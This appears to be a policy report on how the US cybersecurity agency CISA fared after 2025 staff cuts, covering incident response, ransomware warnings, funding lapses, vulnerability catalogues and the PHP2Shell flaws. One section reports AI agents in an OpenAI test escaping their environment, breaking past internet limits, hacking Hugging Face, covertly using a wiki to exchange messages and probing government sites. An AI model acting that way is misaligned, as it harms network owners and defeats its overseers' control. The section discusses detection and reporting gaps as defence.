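In 2026 CISA's leaders broke with the 2025 policy of cutting staff. In March Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. In June Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised to refill about 600 jobs and told Congress that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Taken literally, that would mean CISA needed at least 4,400 people, more than the 3,732 positions it had before the cuts. Mullin may have been speaking loosely or counting new duties.

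The plans are hard to reconcile with the administration's own 2027 budget request, which would pay for 2,528 full-time equivalents. CISA had 2,200 to 2,400 people left after the cuts, so the request leaves room for about 130 to 330 more working a full year. It could cover Andersen's 300 only if the true headcount was close to 2,200, and it could not cover Mullin's 600. The budget came out before Mullin made the promise, and officials may have changed their minds since. To hire more people than the request covers, CISA would need more money from Congress or from elsewhere in its own budget.

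By 9 September CISA had screened and selected about 250 people, who were waiting for security clearances. If all of them joined, they would replace about a quarter of the staff lost in early 2025. The workforce would grow by fewer than 250, because people also leave every year. If one in ten left annually, CISA would need about 230 recruits a year to keep a workforce of 2,300 from shrinking.

Recruitment may also be difficult because applicants have seen the government push out a third of CISA's staff and move others to immigration work, and because the agency went unfunded for two and a half months in early 2026. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that lawmakers and outside experts questioned in June whether the agency could recover. DOGE was the White House team behind many of the government staff cuts in 2025.

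### Replacing expertise

Andersen wants many of the new infrastructure experts to be generalists, saying, "I need people that can pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This makes sense for a small agency that can't predict where the next attack will come. Suppose it has money for ten advisers. If each specialises in one industry, an attack on water companies may overwork one of them while the other nine have little to contribute, whereas generalists could all help.

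Specialists are more useful when the problem depends on the equipment. A generalist can tell a water company to change default passwords and keep its control systems off the public internet, but it takes more specific knowledge to judge whether shutting down a controller that adds chlorine to drinking water would be more dangerous than the intrusion. CISA can ask other agencies for help, such as the Energy Department, the lead federal agency for the power sector, and the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead for water. That only works if they have suitable experts available when an attack happens.

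CISA also lost working relationships that are hard to replace. An experienced adviser knows which engineer at a utility to call at night, and that engineer trusts the adviser enough to admit to a break-in. A new employee with the same qualifications needs time to build that trust. An industry source told Axios that the departures had made it harder for companies to know who at CISA should receive threat intelligence.

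David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's programme to warn organisations at risk of ransomware, was among those who left. A capable new analyst could fill the post but would lack Stern's contacts and experience. The chief AI officer's departure created a similar gap.

New staff could also improve the agency. Some may bring recent experience with AI tools that long-serving employees lack, and a rebuilt team can drop methods that no longer work. But experienced staff have to train newcomers while doing their own jobs, so 250 arrivals would probably add to the remaining specialists' workload for the first few months.

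### The request for an official study

In August 2026 five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, including its senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA and whether it could still carry out its duties, protect critical infrastructure and respond to new threats (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). They wrote that little was known about the effects of the cuts or how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge. They also said the hiring plans appeared to contradict the proposal to eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

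Some people have already reported worse service from CISA. Greig reported that industry leaders and state and local officials had told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" from the agency, and said that staff turnover had caused disruption. A former senior official told Axios that "with hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less". These people were well placed to notice a decline, but they gave no measurements, and former staff may judge the new leadership harshly.

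GAO could test such accounts against internal records of who left each team and how quickly the team handled requests in 2024 and 2026. In August GAO confirmed that it had received the request for this work and was deciding whether to do it. It had published no findings by early December.

CISA is conducting its own review under a strategy it adopted in October, which sets a year-long timetable for assessing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). LoSapio also promised senators a "gap analysis" if confirmed, and said it might lead to a request for more money. Both could identify missing skills sooner than an outside audit, but CISA's leaders would be judging the results of their own administration's decisions.

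## Incident response at a smaller CISA

CISA still answers calls for help, warns victims and publishes advice about cyberattacks. No public figures show whether it has slowed since losing a third of its staff. The losses caused by specific decisions about people and bodies are better documented. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the board that investigated major attacks, and in December the employee who sent CISA's early ransomware warnings resigned rather than accept a transfer. A funding lapse from February to April 2026 kept most of CISA's staff from working and delayed a rule that will require companies to report attacks.

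### Detection and reporting

CISA learns about an attack from its own monitoring, from outside tips or from the victim. On federal civilian networks it uses endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for signs of an intruder. In *Oversight Hearing* (2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee, then acting director Gottumukkala wrote that CISA had expanded its use of this software and that its analysts could spot advanced threats in close to real time. Detection at federal agencies may therefore have improved while the workforce shrank. But CISA has also lost people who ran such programmes. Doubleday reported in *Leader of federal cyber defense programs resigns from CISA* that Shelly Hartsook, an acting associate director who had helped lead the government's shared cyber defences, had left voluntarily. Without figures on how long intruders went unnoticed before and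 after 2025, it is unclear whether the expanded software or the loss of staff affected detection more.

CISA can't monitor most private networks, so it depends on companies to tell it about attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This duty begins only when CISA's overdue final rule takes effect.

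The law gave CISA 18 months after proposing its cyber incident reporting rule to issue the final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. A month before that deadline, the government's regulatory agenda listed May 2026 as the new date, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). The firm's later article, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), says the delay followed comments from industry. Staff losses may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

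The 2026 funding lapse caused a further delay. CISA had planned online meetings with companies in March and April but held them in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). That delay of two to three months was about as long as the lapse. The target for the final rule moved from May to September, though May had looked ambitious anyway because CISA planned to collect views until April. On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the rule might "finally be taking shape". Six days later, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still working on it, 11 months after the deadline.

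The delay affects other companies as well as the victim. If a water company reports an attack within three days, CISA can warn others that use the same equipment. Until the rule takes effect, CISA may never hear about the attack. But reports are only useful if someone has time to read them, and the rule will probably bring CISA many more than it receives now.

### Triage and ransomware warnings

Staff at CISA's round-the-clock operations centre sort reports by urgency. No public figures show how long a report waits. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI then leads the investigation into who carried out an attack, and DHS, now through CISA, leads efforts to help the victim.

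In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. They usually break in some time before they lock anything, and since late 2022 CISA has tried to warn victims in that interval through its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative. Security companies, researchers, internet infrastructure operators and intelligence agencies tell CISA about signs of a break-in. CISA then works out who owns the network and contacts the owner, who may still have time to remove the intruder.

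David Stern, who led CISA's pre-ransomware notification programme, described it in an August 2025 interview. CISA could warn a victim in less than an hour and usually gave the warning on the day it received the tip, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. Even that can be too slow, since some attackers control a whole network within eight or nine minutes of getting in. The programme relied on trust. Researchers shared tips partly because CISA respected their limits on sharing the information and told them what came of it. Some victims, however, suspected that the warning was a scam.

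CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. Stern put the total at 4,300 by August 2025. The remainder covers the end of 2022 and the first seven months of 2025, so the 2025 rate was less than 1,900 a year. If Stern's total was up to date, the pace had probably slowed before he left. Staff cuts could explain the change, but so could fewer tips or changes in the criminals' methods.

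CISA estimates that the warnings saved more than $9 billion in disruption, recovery costs and lawsuits, or about $2.1 million per warning. The true figure is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the organisations would otherwise have suffered a full attack.

Shortly before October 2025, DHS ordered Stern to take a job in Boston with the Federal Emergency Management Agency or leave. He fought the order for nearly three months and resigned on 19 December. People familiar with the matter told Utility Dive that Stern had been the only CISA employee sending the warnings. CISA said the programme "has not stopped", but that statement seems to date from November, when Stern was still there. One person said CISA was preparing several employees to take over. Another said the private groups that supplied most of the tips were reconsidering how to work with the agency.

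There is no public count of warnings for 2026. If CISA sent far fewer than in 2024 while ransomware attacks stayed as common, that would be good evidence that it had lost this function. The risk was partly due to poor management, because CISA had let a programme it valued at billions of dollars depend on one person. No funding cut required DHS to move him.

### Hands-on help and public advice

When a victim asks for help, CISA's specialists can find out how the intruder got in, what they took and how to remove them. CISA still does this work, though state officials and companies have complained of slower service since the cuts. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) covers an advisory on tools that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. In the advisory, CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal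 agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

Greig also listed recent cyber incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture. Nobody has published evidence that the loss of CISA staff allowed any of these breaches. Attackers also have better tools than they did in 2024, which could explain some of the incidents.

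CISA has kept publishing advisories, which let other organisations learn from one victim's experience. According to Gottumukkala, it also issued three emergency directives to federal agencies in 2025. In early February 2026 it issued another binding directive, on network equipment that no longer receives security updates. To measure whether this work has slowed, an auditor would need to know when CISA first learned of each problem and when it published the advice.

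### The Cyber Safety Review Board

DHS set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to find out why governments' and companies' defences had failed in the most serious attacks. The board brought together officials from several agencies and experts from private companies, and published recommendations. It resembled the bodies that investigate plane crashes, but could not force anyone to testify. Its earlier subjects included a flaw in widely used software called Log4Shell, a hacking group called Lapsus$ and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft email accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

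In January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed group that had broken into major American telecoms companies. On 20 January, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that people familiar with the decision described it as part of a drive to cut costs. The department told members they could reapply. heise online's *“Gift” to China* cited a report that the dismissals had "killed" the Salt Typhoon investigation.

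In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to DHS asking it to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). There is no public sign that the board finished its Salt Typhoon review. This is a clearer loss of function than any that followed CISA's staff cuts, because the investigation stopped when the board's members left. The harm is harder to establish, because the FBI, intelligence agencies and Congress could still investigate, and the telecoms companies could fix their weaknesses without a public report. But other companies lost the chance to learn from an independent account of what went wrong.

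### The funding lapse of February 2026

DHS funding lapsed for 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to MEAWW's *1,100 cyber guards gone as Mullin defends 'greatest mission'* (2026). Three days before the lapse began, Gottumukkala told Congress that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work, or 38 per cent. SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) then used the same figures to describe the agency as running at "roughly 38% capacity". However, the figures show the share of staff CISA expected to work, which is not the same as its capacity, and nobody has published a count of how many did work.

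The plan hit CISA much harder than the rest of the department. CISA expected to send home 62 per cent of its employees. DHS as a whole expected to send home about 23,000 of more than 270,000, or less than 9 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Raids to Continue as Shutdown Threatens Cyber, FEMA* (2026). The exception for protecting life and property clearly covers a border guard, but much of CISA's work prevents attacks that may be months away, and DHS (2026) acknowledged that such work was harder to tie to an imminent threat.

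| CISA's work | Plan for the lapse |
|---|---|
| Responding to imminent threats | Continue |
| Round-the-clock operations centre | Continue |
| Sharing urgent information on flaws and incidents | Continue |
| Running shared security services | Continue |
| Security assessments for infrastructure owners | Cancel |
| Exercises and training with outside organisations | Cancel |
| Writing guidance, planning strategy and developing new tools | Stop |
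| Work on the incident-reporting rule | Pause |
| Installing new security services at federal agencies | Delay |
| New binding directives for federal agencies | Possibly delay |

Officials made these forecasts while asking Congress for money, so they had a reason to stress the damage. Some came true. CISA scaled back its operations, according to MeriTalk's *Shutdown Officially Hits DHS, Slows CISA Cyber Efforts* (2026), and it postponed the meetings on the reporting rule. It still maintained its list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. There is no public total of the assessments, exercises and training sessions it cancelled, or of how many it later held.

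It is therefore unclear how long CISA took to recover. The postponed meetings took place in June, at least a month after funding returned, and a backlog of security assessments could have lasted longer. CISA had also had little time to recover from the previous lapse, a 43-day government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. The two lapses left it without regular funding for at least 119 of the 212 days from that date to the end of April.

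The funding lapse is only a partial guide to the effects of the permanent staff cuts. During the lapse, managers kept the people with the most urgent work, and the others could return once funding resumed, but the people who left in 2025 took their knowledge with them. CISA's plan does suggest that a much smaller workforce can keep emergency response going for a few weeks by giving up prevention. Nobody has publicly tied a particular attack to the lapse, but any harm from a cancelled assessment might not appear for months, until someone broke in through a weakness that an assessor would have found.

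### When an AI agent causes the incident

An AI agent can break into a network without being told to. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to find software flaws in a test left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had first got past its limits on internet access on 26 May, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

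Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI got in touch. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee said this when they asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI. Hugging Face and the FBI therefore seem to have known about the attack before OpenAI did.

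Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI had also kept quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents took over the site and used it to exchange messages.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts, seen private information or changed anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

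The same day, the AI research lab Transluce reported a more serious case, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to carry out a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The department said its checks had found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government sites in five states, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. ABC News does not say when the agents visited, so it is unclear how long the agencies went without knowing.

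As in other cases, the agency that runs the website is responsible for checking its systems and reporting any security incident to CISA, which can help with the response, while the FBI investigates possible crimes. ABC News' account mentions no role for CISA, perhaps because the known visits did no damage. Reading a public web page in an unexpected way would not normally count as a security incident.

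The developer holds the records of what its agent did, and may be the only one able to tell whether the same agent went elsewhere. But the planned reporting rule would require the infrastructure company that suffers an attack to report it, not the developer whose agent caused it. The guidance that CISA, NIST and the NSA published in October recommends, but does not require, that developers notify the government. The public learned of the visits to government sites through OpenAI's own review and Transluce's research.

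Even a mandatory deadline would have done little in July if it had started only when OpenAI noticed the attack, so a developer would also need to monitor its agents well enough to catch the problem. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the NSA for testing before release, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Such testing might reveal dangerous abilities, but a check just before release could have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and partly involved an unreleased model.

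Several security experts expect a similar accident to reach a federal network. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), one put the odds at 70%. That is a personal guess, and many of the people interviewed work for companies that sell security products. Their reasons are still plausible, since many agencies have old systems and rely on contractors who also work on commercial networks. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said an accident could begin with an authorised security test. An agency might then be responsible for the AI agent that attacked it or a neighbouring agency.

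Most of those interviewed thought that existing defences would still work, because the agent had used familiar methods such as stealing passwords and moving between connected systems. The main difference is speed. Axios noted that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI's models took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks. A CISA warning that takes a day to pass on might once have been fast enough, but could now arrive after the attack is over. In such cases, automatic limits on what an agent can reach would help more than extra responders. People would still have to work out afterwards which systems the agent had entered and who else to warn.

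There is also no obvious independent body to investigate why the July attack happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have done so, although it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. Members of Congress have instead written to the company for answers. Representative Greg Casar complained in his follow-up letter that OpenAI had still not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet.

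## The public catalogues of software flaws

Defenders learn about most newly found software flaws through three public catalogues that the US government runs or pays for. In April 2025 the contract for running one of them, the CVE list, came within a day of lapsing. A year later NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry in another, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST's analysts had processed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year and still fell behind, so a budget cut does not explain that decision well.

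### From a flaw to a warning

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker first, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers hear about it. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-6491, gives the flaw a shared name, so that a researcher, a security company and a hospital know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA, but other organisations assign most of the identifiers. *CISA’s 11-Month extension ensures continuity of MITRE’s CVE Program* (Paganini, 2025) describes a network of numbering authorities, including technology companies and government agencies, each covering its own field. The programme had assigned more than 274,000 identifiers by April 2025.

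A new CVE record may contain little more than a description of the flaw and a list of the affected versions. NIST's analysts then add a severity score and a standardised list of affected products, a step known as enrichment. Scanning tools can use the product list to find which of an organisation's computers have the flaw, and the score helps the organisation decide what to fix first.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists the much smaller number of flaws that attackers have used or tried to use. Federal civilian agencies must fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline, but the catalogue is only advice for everyone else.

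| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assign an identifier | Numbering authorities, which MITRE coordinates | CISA pays MITRE, and most authorities cover their own costs |
| Add severity and products in the NVD | NIST | NIST, from its appropriation |
| List the flaw as exploited | CISA | CISA, from its appropriation |

CVE-2025-6491 was a routine flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. An attacker could use it to crash a server by sending an extremely long piece of text. The PHP project is a numbering authority and published the record itself on 13 July 2025. CISA added a short assessment less than 18 hours later, according to the entry in a European database, GCVE (2025). CISA recorded that a demonstration attack existed, that attackers could not automate it, and that the damage would be partial. So CISA could still assess at least some flaws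 within a day, weeks after losing a third of its staff.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that the government's money for running and modernising CVE would run out the next day. MeriTalk reported that MITRE had warned the programme's board that a break would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". Existing records would have remained, and numbering authorities with unused numbers could have kept assigning them for a while. But with nobody coordinating the list, organisations would probably have started using different names for the same flaw.

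CISA extended the contract that night. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reported, citing federal contract documents, that the $57.8 million agreement already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, which CISA only had to exercise.

Accounts of the cause differ. A MITRE vice-president, Yosry Barsoum, said CISA had "identified incremental funding" on the morning of 16 April, according to Computer Weekly (2025), which suggests officials had to look for money. CISA said a week later that the problem had been contract administration and that funding had never been at risk. Neither account describes a decision by Congress or the White House to cut the programme. CISA's staff losses that spring may have slowed the paperwork, but no public evidence shows that they did.

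In September 2025 CISA published a plan to keep leading the programme while looking at other ways to fund it. The programme has continued to assign CVE numbers to new flaws since the extension ended in March 2026. But Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) described "renewed uncertainty" about the programme that April.

### Alternatives to CVE

The funding scare strengthened the case for a catalogue that does not depend on one government contract. Members of the CVE board launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). The foundation has not taken over CVE, which MITRE was still running a year later.

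Europe has two alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. A 2022 EU law had already required it, so the American scare did not prompt it, though the scare made it look more useful. GCVE, started by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lets organisations assign numbers to flaws without a central body handing them out.

Both are more useful as backups than as replacements. GCVE lists the PHP flaw above as GCVE-0-2025-6491, for example, but copies the record's text from the CVE list. If CVE stopped, the European copy would preserve the old records, but someone else would have to write new ones. Competing lists could also bring back the confusion over names that CVE was created to end. GCVE reduces that risk by including the CVE number in its own.

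### The NVD backlog

NIST's enrichment work slowed sharply in early 2024, about a year before the Trump administration began cutting staff. NIST blamed a growing number of flaws and a change in the support it received from other agencies. The table uses rounded counts of published CVE records and NIST's (2026) figures for its own work.

| Period | New CVE records | Enrichment by NIST |
|---|---|---|
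| 2020 | About 18,000 | |
| 2023 | About 29,000 | No more than about 29,000 in any year so far |
| 2024 | About 40,000 | Backlog begins early in the year |
| 2025 | About 48,000 | Nearly 42,000, a record |
| January to March 2026 | Nearly a third more than a year earlier | Backlog still not cleared |

NIST says that submissions "increased 263%" between 2020 and 2025, but the counts in the table suggest that they grew to a little over two and a half times the 2020 level. NIST probably meant that the 2025 figure was 263 per cent of the 2020 figure.

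These figures help to separate the effect of lost support from the effect of rising demand. By March 2025 NIST was again processing flaws at about its old pace, but the backlog kept growing because submissions had risen by about a third in 2024. In 2025 NIST processed 45 per cent more flaws than in any previous year. If the number of new flaws had stayed at its 2023 level, NIST could have processed all of them and cleared about 13,000 old entries. Instead, about 6,000 more flaws arrived than it processed.

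Restoring the lost support would not have solved the problem either. Even if NIST had processed a steady 29,000 entries a year, roughly its best pace before 2025, it would have been about 30,000 entries behind by the end of 2025. The loss of support therefore helps explain why the backlog began, but the backlog lasted mostly because demand kept rising. More money might still have let NIST hire enough analysts or automate the work sooner, but the budget would have had to grow with the workload, which takes more than reversing a cut.

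### NIST's decision to enrich fewer flaws

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now prioritises three groups: flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NIST aims to enrich the first group within one business day. Other flaws still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not plan to add details to them.

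NIST also moved every unenriched flaw published in the NVD before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, which removed the backlog from the queue without enriching the flaws. None of them was in CISA's exploited-flaws catalogue, because NIST had always handled flaws in that catalogue first.

Two smaller changes also save time. NIST will no longer routinely score a flaw that the numbering authority has already scored, and it will reanalyse a changed record only if the change materially affects its data, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The first change avoids duplicated work but removes a second opinion. Many numbering authorities are software companies scoring flaws in their own products, so they have a reason to make those flaws look less serious.

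Setting priorities was reasonable because NIST could not process every flaw. At the first-quarter rate, about 64,000 new flaws would arrive in 2026, and NIST would leave about 22,000 without details even if it matched its 2025 record. The old system also left flaws waiting, with less regard for how much harm they could do.

The change mainly harms organisations whose software the federal government does not use. For example, if a clinic's specialist booking system has a serious flaw, NIST may not list the affected products until attackers start exploiting it. The clinic can email NIST to ask for enrichment, but Help Net Security noted that nobody yet knew how quickly NIST would respond. Large companies can buy similar data from security firms, but smaller organisations may not be able to afford it.

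NIST announced this reduction in service and published the figures behind it, whereas the slowdown in CISA's help for victims of attacks is suspected but not documented.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

NIST's figures do not show how many flaws people found with AI, and a CVE record does not have to include how the flaw was found. CVE identifiers do not show the total number of flaws either, because numbering authorities reserve numbers in blocks and leave some unused. For example, the identifier CVE-2026-109618 does not mean that 2026 had at least 109,618 flaws.

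AI cannot explain most of the growth since 2020, because much of it came before AI tools were good at finding flaws. Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, became a numbering authority in February 2024 and soon assigned thousands of identifiers to bugs that might not have received one before. The rise in the first quarter of 2026 came before Anthropic began sharing its Mythos model with selected organisations in April.

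AI will probably matter more in the future than it has so far. When NIST changed its rules, Help Net Security expected submissions to grow faster because Anthropic and OpenAI were giving vetted researchers models that are good at finding flaws. NIST hopes better automated tools will help it keep up, and AI may also speed up enrichment. But someone still has to fix each flaw, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reported that the nonprofit PHP Foundation was receiving more bug reports but had about the same number of contributors.

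### CISA's late access to Mythos

CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release, according to the Institute for Progress. With access, CISA could have tested software that federal agencies and infrastructure companies rely on, and learned what kinds of flaw to expect before attackers had similar tools. Other agencies with access could have shared their findings, but CISA would have depended on them to test the right software.

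Nobody has explained publicly why CISA had to wait. One plausible reason is its weak position in Washington, where it has no confirmed director and no chief AI officer. A lack of money is an unlikely reason, since other agencies got access through decisions by Anthropic and the government. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA would normally have explained the changing threat to policymakers but now lacked "the bench strength" to do so.

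The administration also considered reducing CISA's role in handling software flaws. According to Axios, a May draft of what became EO 14409 would have put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for flaws and fixes, with help from CISA, the NSA and the White House. Until then, CISA had played the central role in warning people about flaws that attackers could exploit.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

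The emergency fixes for PHP in October 2026 tested the whole system. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Estimates suggest that more than 70 per cent of websites use PHP. The table tracks the older flaw, CVE-2026-109618.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside security audit finds the problem, but PHP's developers cannot agree on a fix |
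| 11 August 2026 | A researcher at the security company Calif reports that attackers could exploit it |
| 17 October | Security researchers see the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 21 October | PHP releases fixes, and CISA tells everyone to install them at once |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaw to its exploited-flaws catalogue |
| 29 October | Deadline for federal civilian agencies to fix it |

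The audit had found the flaw two years before the AI review, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's developers worried that a fix might break other software, and work on it repeatedly stalled. In 2026 researchers examined PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the reports that followed showed how serious the flaw was, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Fixing it then became the security team's top priority.

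OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. That made secrecy less reliable, because attackers with similar tools might find them too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Whittaker thought skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

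The plan to give large web hosts the fixes privately before releasing them to everyone worked only in part. Rumours spread on social media, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and PHP brought the public release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also accused another company, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early. Yet there was no wave of successful attacks in the first days. Whittaker credited the private preparation, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

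### What CISA did about PHP

CISA published its alert on 21 October, the day the fixes came out. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA named the safe versions of PHP and said it had not yet observed any exploitation. *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that those two agencies issued urgent warnings too. CISA could therefore still respond quickly to a famous flaw, but this is weaker evidence of how well it handles the thousands of flaws that never make the news.

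The alert was advice, and federal agencies got a binding deadline only five days later, when CISA listed the flaws as exploited. CISA's rules may have allowed it to act sooner, because the catalogue counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and security companies had reported attempts by 22 October. CISA may have wanted firmer evidence. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, noted that Sophos and Palo Alto Networks had reported successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. Nothing public suggests that a staff shortage caused the delay.

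The first well-documented successful attack came at about the same time as the listing. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the AI company Perplexity saw an attacker run code on one of its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attacks. On 28 October, the day before CISA's deadline, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries. "Government-linked" could describe a contractor or another organisation outside CISA's authority, so an earlier deadline might not have prevented that breach.

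The effect of CISA's work is harder to judge. The agency declined to tell Greig what kind of exploitation it had seen or whether there were victims, and it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. Across the whole internet, the security company Censys counted 42 million PHP services, and their operators had fixed more than 10 million of them, about a quarter, by 27 October. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix, partly because versions of PHP older than 8.2 no longer receive updates. CISA advised organisations to take PHP systems offline if they could not update them immediately.

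By December, security specialists were debating whether the reaction had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The small number of known attacks does not settle the debate, because the early warnings may have helped keep that number small. But the warnings also led governments and companies to take websites offline.

Two days after the fixes came out, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for a new job in November. There is no public sign that the departure was connected to the PHP case or to the staff cuts, but CISA has to replace an experienced leader in this field just as researchers with AI tools are expected to report many more flaws.

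## Sharing threat information with states and companies

The main centre for warning American states, towns and schools about cyberattacks lost all its federal funding in 2025, and by June 2026 it had about 70 per cent fewer members. Companies also had less reason to share information with the government in 2025, because the Department of Homeland Security abolished a council where they could meet officials in confidence and a law that protected them from lawsuits lapsed for six weeks. The law is back in force until 11 December 2026 and the council has a replacement. There is hardly any data on how much information the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed in the meantime.

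### Why CISA depends on others

CISA can't monitor most networks outside the federal government, so it relies on others to report attacks. A report mostly helps organisations that the same attackers might target next, while the victim risks lawsuits from customers, an inquiry by a regulator, or the details reaching the press.

Legal protection removes some of these risks. A trusted forum lets companies discuss a weakness with officials without making it public. Free services give small organisations a reason to take part, and some of these services also collect data without anyone having to write a report. For example, a sensor that monitors a county's network for intruders also shows its operator which methods attackers are trying.

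### The multi-state centre

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let state and local governments, including their schools, hospitals and police departments, join MS-ISAC for free. Its services include round-the-clock monitoring, threat intelligence, scans for software flaws and help coordinating incident response (StateTech, 2026). When one member met a new threat, MS-ISAC warned the others.

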